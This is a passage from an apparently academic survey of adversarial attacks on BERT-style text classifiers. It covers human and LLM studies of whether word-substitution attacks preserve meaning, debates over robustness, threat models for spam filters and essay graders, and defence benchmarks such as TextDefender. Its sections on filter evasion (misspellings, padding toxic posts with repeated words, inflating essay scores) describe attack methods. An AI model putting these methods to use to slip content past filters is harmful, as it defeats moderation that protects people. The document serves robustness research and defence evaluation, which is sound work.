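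Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5, and an attack as valid only if all its substitutions were. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of substitutions that are valid, then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$:

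| Words changed | Chance that all are valid |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 9 (TextFooler's average on AG News) | under 0.0003% |

Averaging over the number of words each attack actually changed puts the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning at about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

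The terms shrink so quickly that the result depends mostly on how many attacks changed only one word. TextFooler's total of 4% means that at most about one in six of its successful attacks changed only one word.

### Are the substitutions independent?

The formula assumes that each substitution has the same chance of being valid, whatever happens elsewhere in the text. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but argue that it probably makes their estimate too generous.

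Part of their argument is that the last substitution tends to be milder than the earlier ones, because once several candidates would change the label, all the attacks except PWWS favour the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Suppose that the first of two substitutions is valid 12% of the time and the last 36%. The average is 24%, but the chance that both are valid is 4.3%, not the 5.8% given by squaring the average. However, in a one-word attack the only substitution is also the last, so the formula underestimates the validity of these attacks, which contribute most to the total.

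They also expect readers to be less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because workers rated each substitution separately.

Differences between texts, by contrast, raise the share of valid attacks above what the formula gives. If 48% of the substitutions were valid in half the texts and none in the other half, the average would again be 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid, twice the formula's figure.

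If the substitutions in a text were either all valid or all invalid, the extreme case, and their validity didn't depend on how many there were, the share of valid attacks would equal the share of valid substitutions: 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. Most successful attacks would still fail the test, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on assuming independence, although the range of 96% to 99% does. The sample also adds some uncertainty, since with 24 valid substitutions out of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%.

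### Asking readers for the label

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a much larger survey, in which 378 adults judged over 3,000 original and altered texts. The texts, none longer than 50 words, came from film and business reviews, and nine attacks produced the altered ones. Participants read one text at a time and said whether it was positive or negative.

Human judges gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The study's headline figure of 28.14%, the share of adversarial examples that people would put in a different class, includes disagreement that also occurs on the original reviews. The attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

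The table shows the results by attack. FGA and IGA use genetic algorithms, PSO uses particle swarm optimization, Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its paper's first author, and CLARE takes its words from a language model, as BAE and BERT-Attack do. Participants saw the original and altered texts together and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of being altered |
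| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |

For the top four attacks, the judges' share of correct labels did not differ significantly from their share for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, it was only slightly better than guessing, yet those two were among the three attacks whose texts aroused the least suspicion. A language model is good at finding words that sound right in context, but words with opposite meanings, such as "great" and "awful", often both sound right in a review.

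Attacks with equal ratings for preserving meaning can also differ in how often readers label their texts correctly. The Kuleshov and PWWS attacks had the same average rating, but the share of texts that readers labelled correctly was 12 percentage points higher for Kuleshov.

Changing more words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, but it made the texts less clear, less faithful to the original and more suspicious. This is compatible with Hauser and colleagues' formula, in which every extra substitution is another chance to damage the meaning, since a review can lose much of its detail and still be recognisably negative.

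Participants were much more likely to suspect an altered text when they found it unclear. Altered texts scored 2.60 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 3.44 for the originals. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, close to the 21.43% of unaltered texts they suspected.

The survey reports that people were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%), but this finding looks doubtful. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that there were no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting an error, the two figures are swapped, and people were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors. The figures for individual attacks also suggest this mistake. BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate when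 people saw its texts alone (23.7%), but the highest rate of added errors when they saw the originals too (55.4%). CLARE showed the reverse pattern (53.8% and 16.4%).

### When people write the substitutions

Attacks may produce invalid texts because algorithms choose words badly. Mozes and colleagues' experiment tests this because crowd workers chose the substitutions, with instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the resulting texts, with an average of 3.55 judges per text.

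Only 58% of the human-written texts that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment. The automated attacks did much better:

| Attack | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The last column multiplies the other two. SememePSO is a particle-swarm attack that takes its candidates from HowNet.

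When the human attackers failed to fool the model, 90% of their texts kept the original sentiment. Their successful texts were much more likely to have changed the sentiment readers perceived, and in many of those cases the classifier was right to change its answer. Making a review slightly less negative or less positive may have been the easiest way to lower the model's confidence.

BAE's score of 82% here is far above its 55.4% in the larger survey. Text length probably explains much of the difference. Mozes and colleagues used long IMDB reviews, where many unchanged sentences still show what the reviewer thought. In a short review, the changed word may be the only one that expresses the opinion. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with three attacks on short business reviews, and wrote that the attacks in a way "cheat" by flipping the sentiment.

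### Correcting the success rate

Herel and colleagues used human ratings to correct the attack success rate itself:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \text{success rate} \times \text{share of successes judged valid}$$

Five fluent or native English speakers compared the original and altered versions of up to 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. They rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the two versions had a similar meaning, and an example passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. The table gives the results for TextFooler with its usual sentence encoder, attacking RoBERTa models.

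| Dataset | Success rate | Corrected | Share of successes judged invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sentence film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Herel and colleagues say in their summary that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but their Yelp figures imply 92%.

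These results also provide a rough check on Hauser and colleagues' formula, because the judges rated whole texts, which required no assumption about independence. On Yelp, 8% of TextFooler's successes passed, not far from the formula's 4%. On one-sentence film reviews, 43% passed. The two studies used different samples and questions, but the contrast suggests that TextFooler's validity rate on one dataset can't be applied to another.

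The stricter TFAdjusted needed little correction. With Herel and colleagues' own encoder, its success rate on the film reviews fell from 12.6% to 11.8%. For a looser attack, the corrected rate is a minimum, because the attack stopped at its first success and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

Human judges can also filter out invalid adversarial texts. AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of adversarial texts for several language tasks, ran many existing attacks and had people check the outputs before including them. About 90% of the outputs either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators too.

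### Why attack papers report better ratings

Papers that introduce attacks usually report much more favourable human ratings. Maheshwary and colleagues showed three judges a sample of their adversarial examples without the correct labels. The judges labelled 94% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, and 91% of the altered texts from the entailment dataset MNLI. They also scored each example's similarity to the original as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average was 0.92 for IMDB and 0.88 for MNLI.

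The similarity scores are hard to reconcile with Hauser and colleagues' results. Both evaluations covered WordNet substitutions from PWWS's candidates, and Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted only 13% of those. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed 7.5% of the words in IMDB reviews averaging 215 words, or about 16 words per review. By the formula, practically none of the examples should have been valid.

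*PromptRobust* (2023), which tests how language models respond to altered instructions, also reports a favourable result. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each type of attack they judged. The researchers had first tuned the attacks to preserve meaning, which may explain some of the high acceptance. They left attacks that only add text to the end of a prompt out of the comparison.

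TextFooler shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Study | What judges saw | What they decided | Share valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hauser and colleagues | Short fragments with the changed word highlighted | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 24% of substitutions, about 4% of attacks |
| Herel and colleagues | Original and altered texts | Whether they have a similar meaning | 8% to 43%, depending on the dataset |
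| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | The altered text alone, up to 50 words | Positive or negative | 85.9% |
| Mozes and colleagues | The altered IMDB review alone | How positive or negative | 93% |

Results differ most between studies in which judges assessed meaning and those in which they assigned labels. Maheshwary and colleagues' 94% comes from a labeling task, so it is little evidence of whether the reviews kept their meaning.

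That doesn't explain their similarity score of 0.92. Hauser and colleagues blame the way such studies present the texts. They argue that people asked whether two long documents that differ in a few words are similar will tend to agree without looking for the differences. Highlighting the changed word makes them judge the change itself. Morris and colleagues had avoided the word "similar" because it invites the same mistake.

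But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Herel and colleagues asked about "similar meaning" and still got very low scores on Yelp. None of these studies showed the same examples to different judges and varied only the question or the highlighting, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Highlighting could also make judges too strict. A reader who sees "film" replaced by a highlighted "picture" may look for small differences in meaning that nobody would notice in a full review. An 11-word window can leave out the sentence that makes the intended sense clear. Highlighting suits a test of whether the attack chose real synonyms, while showing only the altered text is closer to what a spam victim or a website moderator would see.

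Another weakness is the small number of judges. According to the survey in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, the papers that introduced these attacks used two judges for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and six for PWWS. Three of the attack papers it reviewed used none. With so few judges, one lenient or careless person can noticeably change the result.

The label test also needs a baseline. In the larger survey, readers mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so an attack that scored 88% could have left every label intact. A score of 94% may likewise be as good as people can do on that dataset.

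### Asking a language model instead

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models as judges. An early example is *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its attack, LLM-Attack, prompts a language model for 15 synonyms of a word that fit its sentence, and does not replace names or pronouns. The researchers compared it with TextFooler and BAE under the same constraints, using two human evaluators.

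| Texts | Humans chose the correct label | Humans suspected alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.2% | – |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% |

All seven percentages match whole numbers out of 92, which would mean 46 texts per row with two judgements each. If so, LLM-Attack's texts did worse than the originals by only one judgement, and TextFooler's did better than BAE's by one. The gap of about 11 points between LLM-Attack and the older attacks is larger, but still uncertain with so few texts.

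TextFooler was the more effective attack overall, despite LLM-Attack's better validity. On IMDB, TextFooler fooled BERT on 76.0% of reviews and LLM-Attack on 53.7%. If the validity figures apply equally to every dataset, TextFooler produced valid adversarial examples for about 60% of reviews and LLM-Attack for about 48%.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 and the human evaluators choose which attack's version of a text was hardest to detect, most grammatical and easiest to understand. Both chose LLM-Attack's version more than half the time on all three criteria. The researchers took this consistency as a sign that GPT-4 has great potential as an evaluator.

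This is encouraging but limited evidence. GPT-4 and the evaluators could favour the same attack overall while disagreeing about many individual texts. Picking the best of three versions also doesn't establish whether any of them is valid. The main measure of validity was whether readers still chose the correct label, and only the two people were tested on that.

Even a high rate of agreement on individual texts can mislead. If people accept 90% of a set of examples, a model that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time without detecting a single bad one. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

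$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. A judge that matched people on every text would score 1.

Another weakness of using a language model as the judge is that an adversarial text may fool it as well as the target. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o may have been confused by some of the LBA examples that it labelled differently from the originals. Human labels for a random sample of both accepted and rejected texts would show how often this happens and whether the judge accepted invalid examples.

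## Do invalid examples show that the models are robust?

If people reject most of an attack's successes, the model may be better than its score suggests. Hauser and colleagues go further, in a paper whose title begins "BERT is Robust!" Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An adversarial example must preserve the meaning of the original text.
2. Most of the examples that attacks produce do not.
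3. Under reasonable constraints, few successful attacks remain.
4. BERT is therefore much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

The title makes a stronger claim than the conclusion. Published success rates could greatly exaggerate BERT's weakness even if BERT were still easy to fool in other ways.

### Does an attacker need to preserve the meaning?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't mention an original. They distinguish five kinds of input that an attacker might need:

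- Indistinguishable: nobody can tell the altered input from a given original.
- Content-preserving: the changes may be obvious, but the content of a given original must survive.
- Non-suspicious: the input can be anything that looks real to a person.
- Content-constrained: the input can be anything that carries a payload, such as an advertisement.
- Unconstrained: the input can be anything at all.

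"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports a search for real systems whose attackers would need an input indistinguishable from the original, which found no convincing case. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can visibly crop the picture to evade detection. A spammer can write a new message around the advertisement instead of altering an existing one.

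In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) also argue that attacks on text need not be imperceptible, because someone posting abuse wants it to pass the filter and still offend. They built an attack called ROCKET from tricks that need no expertise, such as misspelling words and adding distracting ones. In one vulgar post, the word-substitution attack PWWS changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer". The imitation of a real attacker put a space inside the swear word and added "peace" three times at the end.

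By contrast, a 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, argues that invalid words and syntax errors make it hard to attack a real system, because people and grammar checkers notice them. But a reader who notices a misspelled insult still understands it. The objection is stronger for fake reviews and phishing emails, which must convince a reader as well as pass a filter, as Tonni, Faustini and Dras point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025). Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam works better, but they rank fluency below fooling the filter and keeping the harmful content.

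An attacker therefore needs to preserve only the part of the meaning that does the harm. Chen and colleagues had three people rate how well successful examples kept that part, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

| Attack | Toxic posts | Fake reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 1.45 | 2.00 |
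| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |

On toxic posts, the word-swap attacks did badly even by the attacker's own standard. This result supports Hauser and colleagues' criticism of such attacks but counts against their definition. ROCKET's scores show that very visible changes can leave the harmful content intact.

### Do most examples fail?

The answer depends on whether an attack must preserve the text's meaning or only its correct label. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, but readers still recognised the original sentiment in 93% of the altered full film reviews.

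The argument therefore holds only if "meaning" is taken in its strict sense. That sense suits a test of whether BERT understands synonyms. In a test of whether BERT can classify reviews that someone has tampered with, preserving the correct label matters more, and on long reviews most of TextFooler's successes are real errors.

### What strict constraints leave out

With strict similarity thresholds, attacks on BERT succeed on roughly 5% to 15% of texts. This may not be the true failure rate, partly because the thresholds also reject substitutions that people accept.

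A strict attack may also fail because it has almost no candidate words to try. When Hauser and colleagues added a word-similarity threshold of 0.5 to BAE, its success rate fell from 14.27% to 0.32% on AG News and from 31.50% to 0.41% on Yelp. They explain that very few words are both likely predictions and similar enough to pass BAE's two thresholds. An attack with so few candidates would fail against almost any model.

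A failed synonym search also provides no evidence about other kinds of change. On a set of hateful and offensive tweets, Chen and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded against BERT 10.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for ROCKET and 85.4% for DeepWordBug at its heavier setting. The attacks saw only the model's decisions, which probably hurt TextFooler because it normally uses confidence scores to choose words. Even so, an evaluator who ran only TextFooler would have concluded that BERT was fairly robust.

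ROCKET succeeded on these tweets because it was set to add 180 copies of "peace" to posts that averaged 14 words. At six characters per copy, including a space, the copies account for 1,080 of the average 1,083 character edits. A filter that removed repeated words would probably stop this version, so the 72.4% applies only to a filter whose owner has not prepared for this attack.

Morris and colleagues claim only that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" and leave open how BERT would handle careful paraphrases. Mozes and colleagues suggest that word-for-word substitution may be an unrealistic restriction even for people. Their crowd workers fooled RoBERTa 80% of the time in a warm-up task, where they wrote adversarial film reviews from scratch, but 49% of the time when they had to swap words in existing reviews and preserve the meaning. Mozes and colleagues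 did not analyse the warm-up reviews further, so some may have been ambiguous.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap with images when they tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks limited to small changes in each pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit clear.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

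The argument also assumes that a model is robust on a text if the attack's example for that text is invalid, which is doubtful. With the 4% estimate, TextFooler's corrected success rate on AG News is about $0.85 \times 0.04 = 3.4\%$. This is only a minimum, because the attack stops at its first success, even if that example is invalid and a later one might have been valid. BERT therefore isn't necessarily robust on the other 96.6% of texts. Hauser and colleagues' strictest version of the attack found examples for 7.5% of AG News texts, more than twice as many. Nobody rated those examples, but they suggest that the true rate could be well above 3.4%.

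"Robust" can also mean two different things. Let $V(x)$ be the set of valid rewordings of a text $x$ with correct label $y$. Average-case robustness is the chance that the model $F$ correctly classifies a rewording chosen at random:

$$\Pr_{x' \sim V(x)}\left[F(x') = y\right]$$

Worst-case robustness requires $F(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $V(x)$.

Hauser and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy can differ between random and adversarial word replacements. In one test, they made eight random versions of each text, replacing 40% of the words other than stop words, such as "the", with words whose similarity was above 0.5. They then added up BERT's outputs for the eight versions to classify the text. A normally trained BERT still classified 87.9% of AG News texts and 94.5% of Yelp reviews correctly. When TextFooler chose the replacements, with the same word threshold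 and no sentence check, accuracy fell to about 11% and 8%.

Adding up the outputs hides some individual errors, and many of the replacements in both tests would be invalid. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that BERT is robust to typical substitutions but not to ones chosen to fool it.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who is free to choose the text. At the lowest rate in Morris and colleagues' strict tests, 5.3%, an attacker who tried 20 different messages would have a

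$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{20} \approx 66\%$$

chance of fooling the model at least once. With 50 messages, the chance would be 93%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real messages would not be. But the attacker needs only one success and can then send that message to everyone.

In a separate passage of the paper he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow argues that the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. By that standard, a rare error that attackers can trigger every time could be worse than many errors that are hard to find.

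### What a few valid failures can teach

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that valid failures exist. They argue that a success rate of 10–20% with valid examples and a good analysis is much more valuable than 80–90% with nonsense words. This is convincing if the aim is to understand the model. When BERT changes its answer because "film" became "films", a developer has a specific weakness to investigate. If the replacement is nonsense, the right answer is unclear.

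There is less evidence that valid examples make better training data. Morris and colleagues ran two attacks on the 9,595 training reviews in MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set significantly changed the model's robustness to either attack. TFAdjusted's examples may have done less harm partly because there were far fewer of them.

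### Choosing constraints for a spam filter

A spammer starts with a payload, such as a link, a phone number or an offer. The main constraint is that the payload must still work and the reader must understand it. A similarity threshold, a synonym list and a limit on changed words would all exclude messages that a real spammer could send. A test of a spam filter should allow misspellings, added text and complete rewrites.

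Phishing emails must meet one more constraint, because the reader also has to trust them. Tonni and colleagues note that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors and other signs of poor writing. Evaluators could show people only the altered email and ask whether they would trust it.

A spammer usually learns only whether a message got through, so the test should include label-only attacks. It should count an attack as successful only when the filter labels spam as legitimate, since a spammer gains nothing when a legitimate email is labeled as spam.

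The evaluation also has to include unaltered messages. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes a mistake anyway. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the SpamAssassin emails, BERT misclassified 0.7% of unaltered emails, while TextFooler succeeded on 0.2% of the texts it attacked. The 0.7% covers legitimate emails as well as spam, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a defence against TextFooler could easily let more spam through if it raised the error rate on unaltered emails. It could also block more legitimate email, which Gilmer and colleagues consider the worse mistake.

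Looser constraints don't guarantee a successful attack. In the same study, no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts in either spam dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates on such tasks to the label-only setting and to distinctive features of the data. ROCKET was also limited to 30 modifications in emails, which averaged about 300 words, but was allowed 180 in tweets, which were much shorter.

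### Choosing constraints for an essay grader

There are two separate questions about an automatic essay grader: does it give consistent scores when an essay's wording changes but its quality does not, and can a student get a higher score than the essay deserves?

For consistency, preserving the meaning is not enough, because the score also depends on how well the student writes. A clumsy synonym or a grammatical error can keep the meaning and still justify a lower score. Let $M$ be the machine's score and $H$ an expert's. A rewording $x'$ of an essay $x$ reveals an inconsistency if

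$$H(x') = H(x) \quad\text{and}\quad |M(x') - M(x)| \ge t$$

where $t$ should be larger than the usual disagreement between two experts.

A student who is trying to cheat the grader doesn't need an original essay. The attack succeeds if

$$M(x') - H(x') \ge t$$

The student could add memorised phrases or impressive words that don't fit, so a test that allowed only synonym swaps would miss the most obvious strategies. If a teacher also reads the essay, it must not look suspicious. That standard varies with the type of writing, and Morris and colleagues note that a sentence could seem normal in a young child's homework but odd in an academic paper.

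| | Spam filter | Essay grader: consistency | Essay grader: cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting text | None needed | An essay with an expert's score | None needed |
| Main constraint | The payload works and the reader understands it | An expert would give the same score | An expert would give a clearly lower score than the machine |
| Correct grammar | Mainly for phishing | As good as in the original | Only as far as it helps the score |
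| Non-suspicion | For phishing | Not needed | If a teacher reads the essay |
| Attacker's feedback | Delivered or blocked | Full access, if the developer runs the test | One score per submission |

### What the validity findings support

Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they are using adversarial examples to study security or for another purpose, such as evaluating or improving a model. The validity findings have different consequences for security research than for other uses.

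The invalid examples support Hauser and colleagues' modest conclusion that BERT recognises synonyms better than the original attack success rates suggest. Those rates count many changes of meaning as failures to recognise a synonym.

The findings suggest that published attack success rates can both overstate and understate the security risk. Many successful word swaps would be useless to an attacker because they lose the harmful content, while the constraints exclude misspellings and rewrites that would work. To measure the risk, a developer has to run attacks under the constraints that real attackers face.

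Invalid examples are risky to train on because they can teach the model a wrong label. Developers should check the labels before adding attack outputs to the training data, and should not expect valid examples alone to make the model robust.

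## Common benchmarks for text defences

An attack's constraints can change its success rate by tens of percentage points, so a fair comparison of two defences needs the same attacks under the same limits. Early papers on text defences rarely met this standard. According to Li and colleagues, the attacks in those papers differed in how they generated synonyms, how many queries they could make and how many words they could change. Most of the papers also tested their defence against very few attacks.

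Results on the same dataset are hard to compare when papers set different limits on how many words an attack can change. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows 25 replacements on AG News and 50 on IMDB. *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (2023) requires that fewer than 40% of the words change, which is about 17 words in an average AG News item and 83 in an average IMDB review. The second paper's limit is therefore stricter on AG News but looser on IMDB.

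### One set of rules for eleven defences

Li and colleagues' benchmark, often called TextDefender after its code, applies the same four limits to every attack:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Most candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Most words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Most queries | 50 per word of text | 50 per word of text |

The benchmark takes its similarity threshold from TextFooler, which uses an angular similarity score. Li and colleagues describe that score as a cosine, so the benchmark's similarity constraint may be slightly looser than TextFooler's.

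The team ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against BERT models with eleven defences. Ten came from earlier papers and the eleventh, FreeLB++, was the team's own. The existing defences fall into four families:

- Data augmentation (ADA and MixADA) adds the outputs of attacks to the training data.
- Embedding-space adversarial training (PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT) trains on perturbed word vectors.
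- Region-based training (DNE and ASCC) covers the space between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms.
- Random ensembles (SAFER and RanMASK) classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results.

Synonym-based defences were also not allowed to use the attackers' synonym list, which removed much of their apparent benefit. Ensembles had to average their copies' scores instead of counting votes, because the team knew of no effective attack on voting.

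The table gives accuracy under attack for one defence from each family, with two for the ensembles.

| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| ADA | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
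| DNE | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

All eleven defences beat undefended BERT in all six tests, but their ranking changed with the attack. On AG News, RanMASK was the most accurate defence under BERT-Attack, but under TextFooler it was slightly behind ADA and well behind FreeLB++. FreeLB++ ranked seventh under BERT-Attack on AG News and first in the other five tests.

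The defences' rankings also depended on the dataset. SAFER ranked in the middle on AG News but beat the other nine existing defences under every attack on IMDB. ADA was the best existing defence under TextFooler on AG News but the worst of all under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. Each figure comes from 1,000 texts, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points in either direction. The 0.7-point gap between ADA and RanMASK under TextFooler is effectively a tie.

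The way a reader combines the attacks can also change the order. On AG News, RanMASK has a higher average over the three attacks than ADA (44.1% against 41.6%), but ADA does better under its worst attack (38.6% against 37.9%). The worst result is more relevant to security, because an attacker can choose the attack. An attacker can also try all three on the same text, which gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share correct under every attack} \;\le\; \min_j A_j$$

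where $A_j$ is the accuracy under attack $j$. Li and colleagues report each attack separately, so the middle figure is unknown. It could be much lower than the worst single result if the attacks fool the model on different texts.

### Which defences the settings could favour

Li and colleagues chose the limits on candidates and changed words by attacking an undefended BERT. They relaxed each limit until relaxing it further lowered accuracy only slightly. A defended model may still lose accuracy if the limits are relaxed further, because the attack has to change more words to fool it.

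*Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* reports that its attack changed an average of 4.1% of the words in IMDB reviews before adversarial training and 8.5% afterwards. On AG News, the average rose from 15.3% to 23.3%. With an average of 8.5%, many of the successful attacks on IMDB probably changed more than 10% of the words, which TextDefender would not have allowed. Its limits could therefore favour defences that make an attack change more words without removing the underlying errors. Plotting each defence's accuracy against the limit would show whether they do.

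Li and colleagues tuned the limits with five greedy attacks and kept the three that did best against undefended BERT. They left out genetic and particle-swarm attacks. All three attacks they kept rank words by importance before replacing them, so this choice could favour defences that merely disrupt the ranking.

SAFER and RanMASK seem the most likely to benefit, because their random changes can give the same text different scores on different queries. On IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 488 queries per text against undefended BERT and 1,702 against SAFER. SAFER may have fewer adversarial examples, or they may be harder for the attack to find, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark also averaged scores over 100 copies of each text on AG News but only 16 on IMDB, so the scores were probably noisier on IMDB.

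The rules also allowed some defences more prior knowledge of the attacks than others. SAFER, DNE and ASCC were not allowed to use the attackers' synonym list, but data augmentation trains on the outputs of a known attack, which contain that attack's replacement words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation methods need to know the attack in advance. ADA's good results on AG News may therefore be less informative about its performance against an unfamiliar attack.

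The defence settings may have put embedding-space training at a disadvantage, because the team took them from the original papers, and earlier work on these methods had focused on accuracy on ordinary texts. FreeLB++ came from changing one such setting, and the number of training steps it uses on AG News gave the highest robustness in the team's own tests. Its lead over the older methods may therefore partly reflect better tuning for this test.

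### Reusing the benchmark

Later papers adopted TextDefender's attack constraints, but their results are still not interchangeable. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the same constraints and reported 10.2% accuracy for undefended BERT under TextFooler on AG News, about half of TextDefender's 19.1%. Under BERT-Attack, the two papers' figures were almost identical, at 27.1% and 27.2%. *DiffuseDef* made its own random split of the data and averaged over five runs, but the results differed under only one attack, which suggests that TextFooler itself ran differently. The baselines in a new defence's own paper are therefore a more reliable comparison than the original benchmark's table.

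DiffuseDef adds random noise to BERT's internal representation of a text, removes noise with a trained network, and averages ten of the resulting versions. Added to FreeLB++, it scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on AG News under the three standard attacks, while FreeLB++ alone scored between 44.6% and 56.5%. This gain is much larger than the differences between TextDefender's existing defences, but DiffuseDef also uses randomness, which the standard attacks don't account for. The paper also tested two white-box attacks.

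The ranking of defences still depended on the attack. In the same study, ATINTER, which rewrites a suspicious text before classifying it, scored 81.0% on AG News under BERT-Attack but 59.0% under TextBugger.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, followed TextDefender's setup for the competing defences but used the TextAttack library's default attack settings. They tested ten defences, including their own, on data including MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. DNE had the highest accuracy on MRPC under TextFooler, 22.0%, but ranked ninth under TextBugger, with 4.7%, possibly because TextBugger also changes characters, which DNE's training on regions between synonyms doesn't cover.

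Wang and colleagues used three older attacks partly because TextAttack offers limited support for newer ones. Some recent comparisons use even fewer. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* compares its method with eleven other defences on BERT, but only under TextFooler. It tests smaller networks against three attacks.

### Fixed examples instead of fixed attacks

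TextDefender is a targeted evaluation because it runs its attacks separately on each defended model. A static evaluation takes less compute because researchers make the adversarial examples once and reuse them for every model.

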